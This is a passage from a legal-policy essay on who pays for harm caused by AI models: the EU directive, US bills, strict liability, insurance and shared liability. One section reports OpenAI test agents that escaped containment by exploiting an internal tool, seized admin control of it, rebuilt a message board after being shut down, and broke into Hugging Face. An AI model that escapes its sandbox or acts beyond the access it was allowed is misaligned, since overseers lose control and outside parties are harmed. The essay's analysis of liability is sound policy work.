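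Member states can opt out of the defence. Finland and Luxembourg never allowed it under the 1985 directive. Spain excluded it for medicines and food, France for products derived from the human body, and Germany for medicines. The new directive lets countries keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also add new ones, but only for specific categories of product, and only if the change is proportionate and justified by the public interest. A country could in principle remove the defence for certain AI models.

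The directive would do little for the hospital in the running case, because only natural persons can claim under it. A patient whose treatment the attack delayed could sue for injury, but would have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. This would be hard, because security firms want models that can find software flaws. A false claim that the model "cannot" find them might help the patient, because courts consider how the manufacturer presented the product. The developer couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the criminal, because the directive rules this out when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage.

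The hospital would have to rely on national law, which mostly requires fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). METR's president, Chris Painter, later told the US Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 had joined a shared message board, and that about 700 had taken part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

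A lawsuit by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) gives a more detailed account. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI tested the model without the filters that normally stop it from attempting high-risk hacking. The agents were supposed to have no internet access except to an internal copy of a software tool. They used the tool as a message board, exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet by 26 May, and took administrator control of it on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. The agents quickly built another message board, and on 10 and 11 July they used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face's systems.

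So the breach is not a good example of an ability nobody had found. OpenAI was testing the model's hacking because it thought the model might be good at it. OpenAI may not have known how much hundreds of agents could do by cooperating, but the 5 July shutdown suggests that it had already seen signs of that. The failure was in containment, and in an August letter a group of state attorneys general complained that OpenAI had not confirmed that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

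The breach also shows that elicitation can be dangerous, a risk the cost example leaves out. If the $5 million test could cause a $200 million accident, it would be worth running only if the chance of that accident were below 5.5%, because at 5.5% the expected loss equals the test's $11 million benefit. A rule that pushes developers to test harder must also make them pay for accidents during testing.

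None of the lawsuits is likely to establish who pays for a loss of this kind. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. LASST, which sued on 29 September, wants an injunction, not damages. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by "knowingly" accessing Hugging Face's computers or causing its agents to do so. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST also relies on a California statute, in force since January, that bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute still allows arguments about what was foreseeable, so a developer could argue that nobody could have predicted the ability.

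California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state seeks the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. The total fine depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe $200,000 for 80 violations, but $2.5 billion if a million users were misled and each counted as a violation.

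OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab faces. That may be a fair complaint about the attorney general's priorities, but it is a poor defence to a charge of carelessness. In 1932 Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not having working radios, even though few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

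### What Congress might do

The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, the bill would make a developer liable for hacking by its agent if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. It would make an operator liable if the operator knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. These rules are narrower than the strict liability Hawley seemed to describe at the Senate hearing on 30 September, when he summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it".

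This is essentially negligence with constructive knowledge, so victims in the cost example would still bear the remaining $4 million. The bill also provides for criminal penalties, and Murphy said executives might go to prison. Imprisoning someone over a capability they didn't know about but should have would be harsh, especially when experts can't say how much elicitation is enough.

Existing law may already cover cases like OpenAI's. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out that the federal computer fraud statute contains a recklessness standard and allows victims to sue. The firm thinks a company could be liable if it disables a capable model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to outside networks. That reasoning fits a developer that tested carelessly better than one that sincerely believed its model couldn't hack.

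Other proposals go further. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators to consider strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary lists defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty among its grounds. A seller can breach a warranty without knowing that it was false, so a developer that said its model "cannot" do something could owe money however carefully it had tested. The hospital was never a customer, so it might gain more from Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

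It is unclear whether any of this will pass. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party, whose members on the subcommittee mostly stressed competition with China. The Trump administration also supports liability but prefers to rely on existing laws. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who must pay for the damage agents do, or how careful their developers have to be.

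### The case for treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous

American courts impose strict liability on activities such as blasting with dynamite, which stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in the same category. The argument relies largely on AI companies' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that no safeguard is perfect, so some risk remains whatever anyone does. Under strict liability, judges and juries would no longer have to interpret current research to decide what care was reasonable, which would help considerably in cases involving undiscovered abilities.

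Deven Desai, a professor of business law, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026). Desai starts from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The court held that anyone who keeps a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". An agent that gets out of its test environment fits this description well.

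The doctrine excludes activities in common usage, which is an obstacle for a victim of a widely used chatbot but not for a victim of an unreleased research model. Porcaro accepts that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data, though an attack on a hospital might cause both kinds of harm.

Foreseeability is a bigger obstacle for undiscovered abilities, because even this form of strict liability usually requires it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm. In 1994 the House of Lords applied a similar condition to *Rylands*. A tannery's solvent had seeped into a water company's borehole, and the tannery owed nothing because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills happened. English law also excuses a defendant when a stranger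 caused the escape, and in the running case a criminal did the damage. The doctrine therefore suits agents that escape from a laboratory much better than abilities discovered after release.

### Open weights, customers' markets and insurance

In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. Developers that publish their weights usually earn nothing from each copy, so they can't raise prices to cover the cost of liability. They also can't fix or withdraw a model after publishing it. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have argued in a letter to policymakers that open models strengthen defences and increase transparency.

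This objection is good when most of the benefit goes to people other than the developer. But that doesn't make the models less dangerous, and people harmed by a free model have as strong a claim as people harmed by an expensive one. As a compromise, the EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for the software's defects.

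Kahn also warns that AI companies might move into their customers' markets. If a developer has to pay for harm from abilities that its customers' scaffolds bring out, it will want to control the scaffolds, and the simplest way is to stop selling access to the model and sell a finished security service instead. That could prevent some accidents, because one company would see both the model and the scaffold, but it would also leave fewer outside firms like XBOW to look for abilities that the developer's own tests miss. Alternatively, a developer could let customers build what they like if they carry insurance and agree to cover certain losses.

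Insurance may be hard to get, though. *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026) presents a lawyer's account of the gaps in existing cover. To price a 2% chance of a $200 million loss, an insurer has to know that the chance is about 2%, and nobody has good detection rates for a new model's natural abilities. Many developers may also have losses at the same time. An insurer that covers 100 developers, each with that 2% risk, should expect to pay $400 million. If the risks are independent, the chance that claims exceed $2 billion is less than one in 10,000. But if a single new scaffold would bring out the ability in every model, the insurer has a 2% chance of owing $20 billion.

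Few insurers could pay that. But a negligence rule wouldn't make the loss insurable, and would leave it with victims, who know even less about the risk. The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators buy private insurance, they all contribute if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, and the law caps their total liability. A cap for AI would have to be high enough to keep testing worthwhile for developers. In the cost example, a strictly liable developer runs the test only if its liability could exceed $62.5 million.

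### When somebody else brought out the ability

In the running case, the developer made the model, the researcher built the scaffold, a criminal used it, and the hospital may have neglected its software updates. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable, meaning a victim can collect the full amount from either, and the two then settle their shares between themselves. This protects victims because a criminal can rarely pay $200 million.

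The shares still affect how careful each party is. If a strictly liable developer expects to bear 20% of any loss, skipping the $5 million test costs it $4 million and running it costs $5.8 million, so it skips the test. Testing saves it money only if it expects to bear more than about 31%. The other parties also need large enough shares to make them careful, and the shares can't add up to more than 100%.

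A negligence rule avoids this problem, because a court can charge the whole loss to a party that skipped a worthwhile precaution. A sensible compromise would be to ask first whether anyone was careless, and to divide the loss by fixed shares only if nobody was.

A company that fine-tunes a model is the last to change the weights and can test the result, so it should usually pay for harm caused by an ability that its training supplied. If ten examples were enough to bring the ability out, the developer could easily have found it the same way and should bear more of the cost. Under the EU directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer, but isn't liable for defects in parts that the modification didn't affect. That distinction is easier to apply to a car with new brakes than to a model,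 because fine-tuning may change every weight slightly.

When a company sells a scaffold with a model inside, the directive treats the model as a component. If the model is defective, its maker and the seller of the whole product can both be liable. The model's maker may avoid liability if the fault lies in the design of the whole product. A scaffold builder should pay more if it supplied a library of working attacks than if it added only a notebook and a way to run code.

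Holding a researcher heavily liable for publishing a scaffold would be a mistake, because it would discourage the work that reveals these abilities. But it would be reasonable to require the researcher to warn the developer first and allow time for a fix, as security researchers often do with software flaws. A developer that ignored such a warning would have actual knowledge and would have to pay under any of the three rules.

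Users' responsibility varies even more. A criminal user should pay first, if anyone can find them. VandeHei and Allen expect companies that deploy agents to face substantial penalties too, even when they intended no harm. That seems right for a company that switched off safeguards or gave an agent passwords it didn't need, but not for one that followed the developer's instructions and had no means of discovering the ability. A general warning shouldn't be enough to shift the cost to such a user. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling that Google is liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the argument that users can check the answers themselves, and checking a search result is far easier for a user than finding a hidden ability in a model.

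Courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime, but less so when the crime was foreseeable. Break-ins are the obvious danger of a model that can find software flaws. The developer in the running case skipped a cheap precaution, so it should probably pay most of the damages that the criminal can't. The hospital should probably pay a smaller share of them if it ignored an update that would have stopped the attack.
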